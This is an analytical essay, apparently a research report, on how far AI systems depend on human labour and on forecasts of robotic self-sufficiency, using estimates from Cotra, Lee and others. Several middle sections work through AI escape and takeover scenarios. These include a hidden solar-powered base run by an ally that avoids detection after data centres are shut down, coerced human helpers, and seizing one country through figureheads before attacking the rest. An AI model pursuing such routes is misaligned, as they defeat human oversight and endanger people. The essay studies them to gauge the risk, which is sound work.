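Cotra then explained that the thousand people would work alongside millions of robots, doing the odd jobs that the robots couldn't. Almost fully automated factories already work this way, with a few tasks like picking things up and putting them down left to people. Lee still thought thousands would be far too few, because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine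 in Chile, a person still has to be there for the remaining 1%.

A rough calculation shows why Lee's point matters. Suppose 30 million people sustain the AIs and robots take over 99% of the work. If the rest could all be done in one place, 300,000 people could do it. But if the AIs' supplies come from 100,000 mines, factories and depots, and each must have one person present at all times, they need

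100,000 × 4.2 = 420,000 people,

since it takes 4.2 people to fill one post around the clock. Automating even more of the work wouldn't reduce that number until some sites needed nobody at all. Traveling crews would reduce it. With one post for every 20 sites, 21,000 people would be enough, though a broken machine might wait days for help.

Other people would also have to provide these workers with food, housing and medical care. Even so, tens of millions seems high for AIs that don't need most of what a modern economy makes. Lee was considering a whole civilization, with its many products and inputs, and was unsure whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

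The number of people needed also depends on how long the AIs have to last. A few hundred people might keep a data center and its power plant going for months if they had fuel and spare parts. Over ten years, the AIs would also need people to make batteries, pumps and chemicals. Cotra wants researchers to track the number because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

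### What humanoid robots can do in 2026

People are now building humanoid robots by the tens of thousands. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of that year, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year differ. Counterpoint has just over 22,000 worldwide. The market-research firm IDC counted more than 19,000 from China alone, or 77.9% of the world total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). That implies a total of about 24,000. A Chinese industry report claimed more than 40,000 from China, or 97% of the total, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid.

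Few of these robots do the kind of work the AIs would need. Counterpoint Research's *global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent yoy in h1 2026* (2026) estimates that over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Manufacturing and warehouses together received about 4,000 robots, mostly suited to standardized tasks like moving, sorting and inspecting goods. At a Beijing conference in August, a humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0 demonstrated how it could inspect a power facility. The AIs would need such inspections, but they would also need repairs such as replacing a switch, which is harder than inspecting one.

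If all 38,000 robots from the first nine months could work day and night as well as a person does, they would do the work of 160,000 people working 40 hours a week, which is under 1% of Cotra's tens of millions. AIs confined to one developer would also have to get control of the robots by buying them openly or hacking into other people's, since most come from Chinese companies and belong to theme parks, shops, factories and laboratories.

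### Hands, durability and control software

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, a software update could make the robots already in use much more useful, and a lab full of AIs might be well placed to write it. Lee thinks hardware is a serious obstacle too, because human hands are better at delicate work and human bodies can keep working for decades.

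Remotely operated robots help separate the two explanations. The person controlling the robot already supplies a very good brain, so anything the robot still can't do is due to its body or the information it sends back. The commenter on Byrnes's essay "Foom and Doom" pointed out that students have built remotely operated robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, even without fingers. That supports Cotra's view for household chores, but repairing a pump may require feeling whether a thread has caught.

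The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks humanoid robots lack the sense of touch they need for dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he explains that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. In one experiment, a person took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With numbed fingertips, the same person dropped and fumbled the matches and took about four times as long.

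Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope to teach robots dexterity from videos of people doing tasks, much as language models learn from text. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare the right data. The telephone industry, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal people need to understand speech. Videos don't capture touch, and nobody has a comparable way to record it and play it back. Brooks adds that no one has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, so most factory robots use simple grippers or suction cups.

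Brooks has a stake in this, since Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money, but the data problem is real. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Collier mentioned giving robots other kinds of sensors as a possible answer. Self-driving cars use lidar and radar because cameras can't do everything an eye does.

The match experiment also gives some reason for optimism about robots, because the person with numb fingertips did eventually light the match. AIs that could wait four times as long for a repair might manage with robots that have clumsy hands, as long as a failed attempt didn't break anything. The AIs could also change the equipment to suit the robots. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. But AIs confined to one developer would have to work, at least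 at first, with buildings and machines made for human hands, including the dense cabling that Meta's robots still can't handle.

Durability could be as important as dexterity. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. If repairing it took another robot one day, a fleet of such robots would spend a seventh of its working time on repairs. If making the new motor took six more days of robot labor, the fleet would have no time left for anything else. There is little public data on how long humanoids last in hard use. The largest manufacturer, AgiBot, had built 20,000 robots by September, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) quotes the company as calling long-term maintenance an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype.

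### A server, some solar panels and two robots

The AIs would need much less labor if they replaced the large data centers with a small base. In one example, discussed in an exchange under Byrnes's essay, a solar-powered AI uses two remotely operated robots to scavenge parts after every human has died. A critic in that exchange objected that robots, panels and chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it, and that rebuilding the ability to make robots would take at least 300 to 3,000 years.

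It's possible to estimate the size of such a base. A server with eight modern accelerators draws about 10 kW. If solar panels produce 20% of their rated power on average, over days and nights, the server needs

10 kW ÷ 0.2 = 50 kW of panels,

which would cover roughly the area of a tennis court. To run through a 15-hour night, it needs 10 × 15 = 150 kWh of storage, or the batteries of two or three electric cars. Losses in the batteries, extra cooling and the robots' own charging would raise both figures somewhat. A cloudy week would require far more storage, but the AI could simply pause until the sun came back.

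By the earlier estimate of 7 million digital workers on 2 GW, this base would support about 35. They could not be copies of a very large model, because the 80-terabyte model that Shulman discussed would need more than 60 such servers just to fit in memory, and over 3 MW of panels to power them. The AI could keep the full weights on cheap storage and run a smaller model in the meantime.

Everything in the base could keep working for more than a few weeks, except perhaps the robots. The table gives rough estimates of how long the equipment might last, in the order in which it would probably break.

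| Part | When it might fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot joints, cables and grippers | Weeks to months of steady work | Parts from other robots of the same model |
| Server fans, power supplies and drives | 3–10 years | Parts from other servers |
| Batteries | 10–15 years, sooner in hot weather | Other batteries, although these age in storage too |
| Inverter, which converts the panels' current for the server | 10–15 years | Inverters from houses |
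| Accelerators | Years to decades | Other chips |
| Solar panels | 25 years or more, barring storms | Other panels |

The robots would also have to keep the panels clean, and a flood, a fire or a nesting animal could end the experiment early.

Whether two robots are enough depends on how often they break. Suppose each breaks down at random after *T* days of work on average, and the other can repair it in *r* days. The average time until both are broken at once is

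1.5*T* + *T*² ÷ 2*r*.

If repairs take a day, two robots that each fail once a week would both be broken at the same time after about five weeks. That would take about 16 months if each failed once a month, and more than 180 years if each failed once a year. The opponent's estimate of "weeks or months" is therefore realistic for Lee's robot with the bad elbow but not for a durable one. With monthly breakdowns and one repair at a time, adding a third robot would extend the 16 months to about 14 years.

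The formula assumes that spare parts never run out and that the robots don't all fail for the same reason. It also assumes that one robot can repair another, which takes the kind of dexterity that Brooks thinks robots lack.

The base would be easier to run while people were still alive. An ally could order a new inverter or robot arm online, and neighbors might assume the base was a small start-up. Without a grid connection, it would have no electricity meter that could reveal it. A hidden base like this could keep some AIs running after outsiders had shut down the developer's data centers. But 35 digital workers with two robots would be far from able to take over the world, and buying more hardware would increase the risk of discovery.

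### From a small base to an industry

The AIs couldn't scavenge forever, so they would eventually have to make things themselves. Shulman described an industrial "seed", a compact set of flexible machines that could make the tools to make other tools and gradually rebuild a whole economy. Shulman compared its compactness to that of digital storage, which can hold a national library's books in very little space. The seed might work less well than today's specialized factories, but that wouldn't matter as long as it made parts faster than they wore out.

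As an example of that last condition, if a seed loses 10% of its equipment each year and makes new equipment equal to 15%, it grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years. If it makes only 9%, it shrinks by 1% a year and eventually disappears, however clever its designers are. A seed with very good machines might grow much faster than 5% a year.

Nobody has built such a seed, and a compact one would need inventions that the AIs had not yet made. However, the parts that are hardest to make could come from a stockpile. A base with enough spare accelerators could leave chipmaking until last and start with simple parts such as brackets, cables and motors.

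The commenter on Byrnes's essay thought that chipmaking could be much simpler too, because today's supply chain is designed for low cost. One possibility is electron-beam lithography, which draws a chip's pattern with a beam of electrons instead of projecting the whole pattern with light. It can draw finer details than ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and the commenter considered the equipment far easier to build. But it is extremely slow, so the AIs might need millions of the machines, in warehouses covering square kilometers. This would remove the dependence on ASML but not the need for pure silicon, etching and all the other steps.

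Someone in a similar debate elsewhere online proposed a more modest base that could outlive humanity, consisting of a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. One participant doubted that even ten thousand robots could easily survive for more than a few years and go on to build new GPUs. The reply was that the AIs would inherit every chip, tool and warehouse on Earth and could take a century if they needed to.

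That reply works only after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Survivors would be using the same warehouses and could attack the base.

### Skills that the AIs have never tried

All of these plans require the AIs to do physical work they have never done. The AIs must either gamble their survival on untested skills or practice where people might notice, a dilemma described in Heninger's AI Impacts post. Better robots wouldn't remove this dilemma, because most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn a trade.

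How big the gamble is depends on whether the AIs get a second chance. Suppose they must carry out 200 essential tasks without help, and each has a 99% chance of working the first time. The chance that all of them work is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

If the AIs can try each task again after a failure, with the same odds, the chance of failing a given task both times is one in 10,000, and the chance of completing all 200 tasks rises to 98%. Second attempts require spare parts and time, and the first failure must not destroy anything essential. AIs that relied on diesel for two days would have little time to learn from their mistakes, whereas AIs with solar power and a warehouse of parts might have years. The tasks would also have to be fairly independent. If the AIs had misunderstood something basic about robots, for example, they might fail at many tasks for the same reason.

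Heninger's dilemma is strongest for chip factories and electric grids, which nobody can practice running in secret, and much weaker for a small base. An ally could set up a few servers, some solar panels and two or three robots in a barn and let the AIs maintain them for a year. Visitors would see an interesting robotics project and little cause for alarm. The AIs would learn whether they could replace a fan or a battery, but little about how to make one.

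The AIs could also avoid the gamble by keeping the experts alive and getting them to cooperate until the AIs have learned from them. Heninger thinks this would be significantly harder than winning over a small, selected group, because the experts are spread around the world and the AIs would need all the relevant ones.

### Taking control of one country

A government has authority over workers, power plants and land, so AIs that controlled a government would gain many of the things they lack. The LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* outlines a three-step route for AIs without superhuman genius or miraculous technology.

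1. AI gains control of one country by manipulating people and cooperating with them. It might advise a politician who wins an election, run an electronic system of government or arrange a military coup.
2. It builds a large robot industry there, in which robots make more robots and humanoids operate machinery designed for people.
3. It attacks the rest of the world.

The first two steps would have to stay secret, because other countries would object to an AI takeover anywhere and could attack before the robots were ready. The AI would therefore rule through human figureheads. According to the post, the second step would probably take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty.

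A year seems much too short. Even Terafab, with a very aggressive, publicly announced schedule, aims for volume production more than two years after construction began. Keeping the project secret could also be difficult because, as the post notes, the robot industry would have to become comparable in size to the whole world economy. Building it underground would help hide it but would rule out on-site solar power, so the AI would need fuel deliveries or long cables.

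If an AI controlled a country's government, the people who run the power plants would be working for that government, and most of them would have no reason to refuse. Foreign governments could stop selling the country chips, but they could not send an employee to cut the power. They would have to use sanctions or force, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons. Gaining control of a country would be the hard part for AIs inside one developer, since they would have to do it from rented data centers and probably in competition with other companies' AIs.

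### Biological and molecular machines

More speculatively, the AIs could skip conventional robots. Cotra suggests that very intelligent systems in a data center might direct people and robots in laboratory experiments to develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Shulman described organisms engineered to do physical tasks or even compute. Living things multiply quickly from common materials, so a working design could spread without mines or chip factories.

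Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades. Airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are far from building a machine that is as energy efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. A human finger heals after a cut, and no factory can make a robot finger that does.

Even if such organisms could do the physical work, the AIs might still need chips to run on. The LessWrong post on the one-country route assumes that AI could not move its computation into living tissue. The commenter on Byrnes's essay disagreed, arguing that because brains exist, it must be possible to grow brain-like computers in vats. The existence of brains shows that living tissue can compute, but not that anyone could transfer an existing AI into it. Shulman concentrated on other routes to takeover partly because such technologies are less certain to work.

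## Forecasts of when AI could maintain itself

If robots ran the mines, factories and power plants, AIs would no longer need people to supply them. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee have debated when that could happen, and their forecasts are at least 40 years apart.

Both use Cotra's milestone from Planned Obsolescence, a self-sufficient AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely without people. To continue indefinitely, the AIs would have to find new energy and materials as old sources ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what people know today. A solar-powered server maintained by two robots would not meet the milestone even if it ran for decades, because it could not make a new chip.

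### Ability and deployment

Suppose an AI knew how to run a power plant through robots, but utilities still employed people and had bought no robots. If everybody died, the AI would lack the robots it needed to run the plant. It might find a way around this, but the milestone requires robots and machines that are already in place, or that the AIs could build before their supplies ran out.

Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and chip-equipment makers to race to automate themselves once they can, and expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay them by a couple of years at most. The AI industry faces few consumer regulations and likes new technology, and an AI company could buy up suppliers that were slow to automate. This argument fits chip designers better than it fits electric utilities and mines, which need permits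 for much of what they do.

People may not be able to tell when AI becomes capable of maintaining itself. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work but people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain. During that period, it wouldn't be clear whether the AIs could manage without those people, and the only conclusive test would be to remove them.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In a conversation that Cotra and Lee published later that year, Lee put the chance of such a population existing within 20 years at less than 10%. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

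Lee's main reason comes from writing about robots. Six years before the conversation, Lee went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks this is probably because it took time to make them reliable and easy to repair, people had to maintain them, and the profit on each delivery was small. Lee doesn't think they needed a technological breakthrough.

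The other precedent is Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. According to Lee, its software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Cutting errors to a hundredth in this way would take between six and seven years if the error rate halved every year, but 13 if it halved every two years. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee expects the company to need years more to build enough cars and get permission to run them.

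Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical and office work at the same time, as they are already trying to do, and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together by training on a very broad range of text. Cotra expects robots to learn physical jobs in a similar way, including jobs too obscure for anyone to automate separately. Cotra also thinks the main obstacle to self-driving cars was the software rather than the car, so better AI might remove much of the delay that worries Lee.

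Waymo's long wait for good software may be a poor guide to a world with much better AI, but Starship expanded slowly even with working robots. However, delivering food earns very little, and a company that can earn billions of dollars from a data center has far more reason to pay for robots that would let it build another.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a further reason for delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra in Asterisk. He argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn them by doing real tasks inside organizations. Organizations may not want to take part until the system's errors are fixed. This applies strongly to power plants, where a mistake during training could black out a city.

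### From AI research to AI production

Another post in Planned Obsolescence divides the path into smaller steps. Cotra defines three levels of automation for any industry:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

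In a hypothetical industry where people and AIs together make 100 units a year, AIs would have reached adequacy if they could make five alone. They would have reached parity if they could make 50 alone while people alone could make only 40, and supremacy if they could make 105 alone. Computers have already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner makes them play worse.

According to Cotra, no major industry has yet reached even adequacy. Farm machines have greatly increased harvests, but they would stand idle without people. Lee's point about the last 1% of the work applies most strongly here, because if that 1% is essential, output without people still falls to zero once stocks run out.

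Cotra applies the three levels first to AI research and then to AI production, which includes chips, factories, power plants and everything else AIs run on. That gives six milestones, in this order:

1. AI research adequacy, which Cotra expects within a couple of years and would not be totally shocked to learn had already happened
2. AI research parity, perhaps another couple of years later
3. AI research supremacy, within a year after that
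4. AI production adequacy
5. AI production parity
6. AI production supremacy

Production adequacy is closest to a barely self-sufficient AI population. Production supremacy is far beyond it. Cotra thinks that by then people would be worse than useless at any physical goal with a measurable result, such as mining ore or launching something into space. She also thinks every country would rely on fully automated armed forces, and that AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

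Cotra expects that after research supremacy, AI will learn physical skills from much less data, so reaching the last three milestones would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Those two tasks include most of what Lee thinks will take decades.

### Forecasts that leave out physical work

Better-known forecasts are mostly about the research milestones. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts because METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speedup that large under a 4% chance of happening by November.

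They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is close to Cotra's research parity. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions and gave a median forecast of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. The acceleration METR later measured at Anthropic suggests that this date is too late.

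A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave much later dates. Asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) answered 2047.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Requires physical work |
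|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No |
| METR | Over 99% of AI research automated | Median late 2032 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical jobs | Medians of 2047 and 2050 | No |
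| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI population | More likely than not by early 2036 | Yes |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI population | Median around 2076 | Yes |

Cotra expects AI to run power plants and chip factories more than ten years before the panel expects it to master office work. If the panel is right, AI will probably become self-sufficient even later than it masters office work. But the AI Futures Project's dates don't imply that AI will be self-sufficient in 2028, because an AI that could do every office job would still need people for physical maintenance such as replacing pumps.

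Forecasts of physical automation are fewer and vaguer. Continuum Economics, a consultancy, cites McKinsey's view that humanoid robots will not be widely used until around 2035. The AI Futures Project has published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even with this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That would mean very extensive automation, but the AIs would still depend on people if some of that 8% did essential work.

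### How fast the number of robots could grow

Cotra asked Lee whether people should simply extrapolate the trend if production of a truly capable robot were doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts. If a factory makes *A* robots in its first year and yearly output grows by a factor of *g*, the total after *t* years is

*A* × (*g*ᵗ − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1).

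If production starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles annually, the total built after ten years is 10,000 × 1,023, or about 10 million. The table also shows the results for faster growth and a higher starting point.

| First-year output | Growth | Total reaches 10 million after | Total reaches 100 million after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Doubles every year | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 10,000 | Doubles every six months | 5.8 years | 7.4 years |
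| 50,000 | Doubles every year | 7.7 years | 11.0 years |
| 50,000 | Grows 3.1-fold every year | 5.3 years | 7.4 years |

The last row matches recent growth in humanoid robot shipments. Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, 210% more than in 2025, according to Yicai's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

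Counts of robot shipments in 2026 differ by about a factor of two, but if output doubles every year, starting with twice as many robots brings each forecast date forward by only about a year.

Cotra thinks tens of millions of workers now sustain the world's AIs. Ten million robots would replace 42 million workers if they worked around the clock and as well as people do. If there were 50,000 robots in 2026 and the number doubled every year, there would be 10 million in 2033 and 100 million at the end of 2036. Factories would have to make about 50 million robots in that last year, roughly half the number of motor vehicles the world makes in a year.

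This arithmetic also fits Lee's view. Lee expects the move from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years, and annual doubling from 10,000 reaches 100 million in a little over 13 years. They disagree about when to start counting, since Cotra might start with today's robots, whereas Lee would wait for ones with human dexterity and durability. If expansion takes 10 to 20 years, Lee's 50-year median implies that an adequate prototype is 30 to 40 years away.

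### Breakdowns

The number of robots built also overstates the number still working. Suppose output doubles every year and robots fail permanently at random after *L* years on average. The share of all robots ever built that still work settles at

0.693 ÷ (0.693 + 1/*L*).

With an average life of one year, 41% would still be working, and annual doubling would make up the shortfall in about 1.3 years. With an average life of one month, only about 5% would still be working, and the delay would be a little over four years. Breakdowns therefore postpone the date rather than prevent it, as long as the factories can keep doubling their output.

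They may not be able to if the robots' work has to cover the cost of replacing them. A robot that works around the clock at $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so a $30,000 robot would earn back its price in about six weeks. Lee's robot, whose elbow fails after a week, would do about $5,000 of work between failures, which could still be profitable if each repair cost a few hundred dollars. If each repair cost $6,000, the owner would lose money on every robot, and producing more of them would increase the loss.

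AIs at war with their suppliers would care less about money, but repairs would still use up their robots' labor.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

The $30-an-hour example comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), part of a project that Holden Karnofsky started. The paper estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots replaced all human labor but technology did not otherwise improve. Without a shortage of workers, growth depends on how quickly factories and machines can produce more factories and machines.

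The principle is the same as for Shulman's industrial seed. If machines produce new machines worth 70% of their own value each year and 10% of the stock wears out, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 1.2 years (0.693 ÷ 0.6).

The full model divides the US economy into 398 sectors and uses government data on what each buys from the others, how much equipment it needs and how fast that equipment wears out. It then calculates which mix of industries grows fastest when they reinvest everything. The table adds realistic costs one at a time and assumes that factories run around the clock except for normal maintenance.

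| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace labor at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to become useful | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Other forecasts give similar or faster rates. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought estimated an initial doubling time of about a year. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doubling and described three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. Carl Shulman suggested in an interview with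 80,000 Hours that doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate, since some complex organisms copy themselves in days. Rapid copying is therefore physically possible, but nobody yet knows how to make an industrial economy do it.

In the first phase, the economy could grow very fast while the AIs still depended completely on people, so rapid growth would not be good evidence that they had become self-sufficient.

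A reader of the LessWrong copy of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the main bottleneck might be doubling the production of advanced chips every year, but thought this was unlikely to prevent fast growth. The reply distinguished between growth starting from today's mix of factories and growth after the economy has adapted. The model describes the second case, in which machinery makes up 17% of the economy instead of 1%. The shift to that economy would take several years.

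The model also assumes that every industry can expand in small steps. This would be a problem for AIs starting from a small base, because they couldn't build a tenth of an advanced chip factory and double it later. If an industrial base worth $1 billion doubled every 1.2 years, its entire value would take roughly five years to reach the $16.8 billion initially planned for Terafab.

These growth rates all assume that automation is complete, so they describe how fast an automated economy could grow after that point and can't predict when AI could become self-sufficient. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, an automated economy that began at 1% of the size of the rest of the world's economy would catch up in about eight years, so outsiders who still had the advantage when AIs became self-sufficient might not keep it for long.

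### Whether AI research would speed this up

If AI systems overtake human researchers in 2027, they could work on robots next. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI capable of office work could soon do physical work too, because the necessary machines are relatively easy to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the clumsiness of current robots as a problem that advanced AI could easily solve.

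Faster research would not speed up all of the work. Suppose automating the supply chain would take 20 years, with 12 years of research and software development followed by eight years of testing, construction and permits. In METR's conservative model, AI multiplies research output by 300 to 3,000 by 2035. A 300-fold speedup would shrink the 12 years of research to about two weeks, but the total would still be just over eight years. Speeding up research another tenfold would save less than two weeks.

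AI could also shorten the remaining eight years, for example by testing many robots at once or simulating a factory before building it. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. The effect of AI research depends on how much of the delay comes from a lack of good ideas. Lee's forecast could be far too late if good software would make existing robots useful, but much less so if useful robots require a new kind of mechanical hand and millions of durable copies of it.

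### Signs to watch

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what evidence would change their minds over the next two or three years. Both would watch robot production and abilities, and Lee would especially watch cost and repairs. Cotra would like to see a graph of progress in robot hands and to know whether $100 million is enough to build an excellent hand. If general-purpose robot software stopped improving, Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer.

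Lee and Cotra interpret some signs differently. Lee regards humanoids as the best early warning, because specialized robots usually still need a person to carry parts or fix them. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would count any kind of machine as a sign if it took over more of the work of making chips and electricity.

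Production is growing much faster than the annual doubling they discussed, and some humanoids now have factory jobs. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that AgiBot's robots work on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts. UBTech raised the 2026 shipment target for its industrial Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. In March, a Galbot robot passed its acceptance test on a production line at the battery maker CATL. The robot has two arms but moves on wheels, so it is partly the kind of specialized machine that Lee expects to work alongside people.

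Prices are also lower than many forecasts assumed. TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？* reports that UBTech's full-size U1 starts at 119,800 yuan, or about $18,000, although one critic called it an expensive chat companion. Global Times reports that AgiBot earned nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids. That is at most about $31,000 per robot, close to the $30,000 in the growth model. But the model assumes a robot that can do a person's job, and most of AgiBot's cannot.

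| Sign | Reading in late 2026 | What would favor Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Simple grippers and suction cups still dominate in factories | Durable hands that can handle cables and small fasteners |
| Cost | Some full-size humanoids start at about $18,000 | Similar prices for robots that can do skilled work |
| Repair intervals | Very little public data | Months or years of hard work between repairs |
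| Production | Over 50,000 humanoids expected in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure | Continued doubling, with most robots going to industrial jobs |
| Human share of work at chip factories and power plants | No complete measurement | A steady fall toward zero, including in maintenance |

The last row measures dependence most directly but has the least data. Cotra has proposed mapping which tasks people and machines do at every stage of the supply chain, including TSMC and power plants, and updating the map over time. Terafab's larger complex is planned to employ thousands of people, so even the newest chip factories will not be close to running without people when they open.
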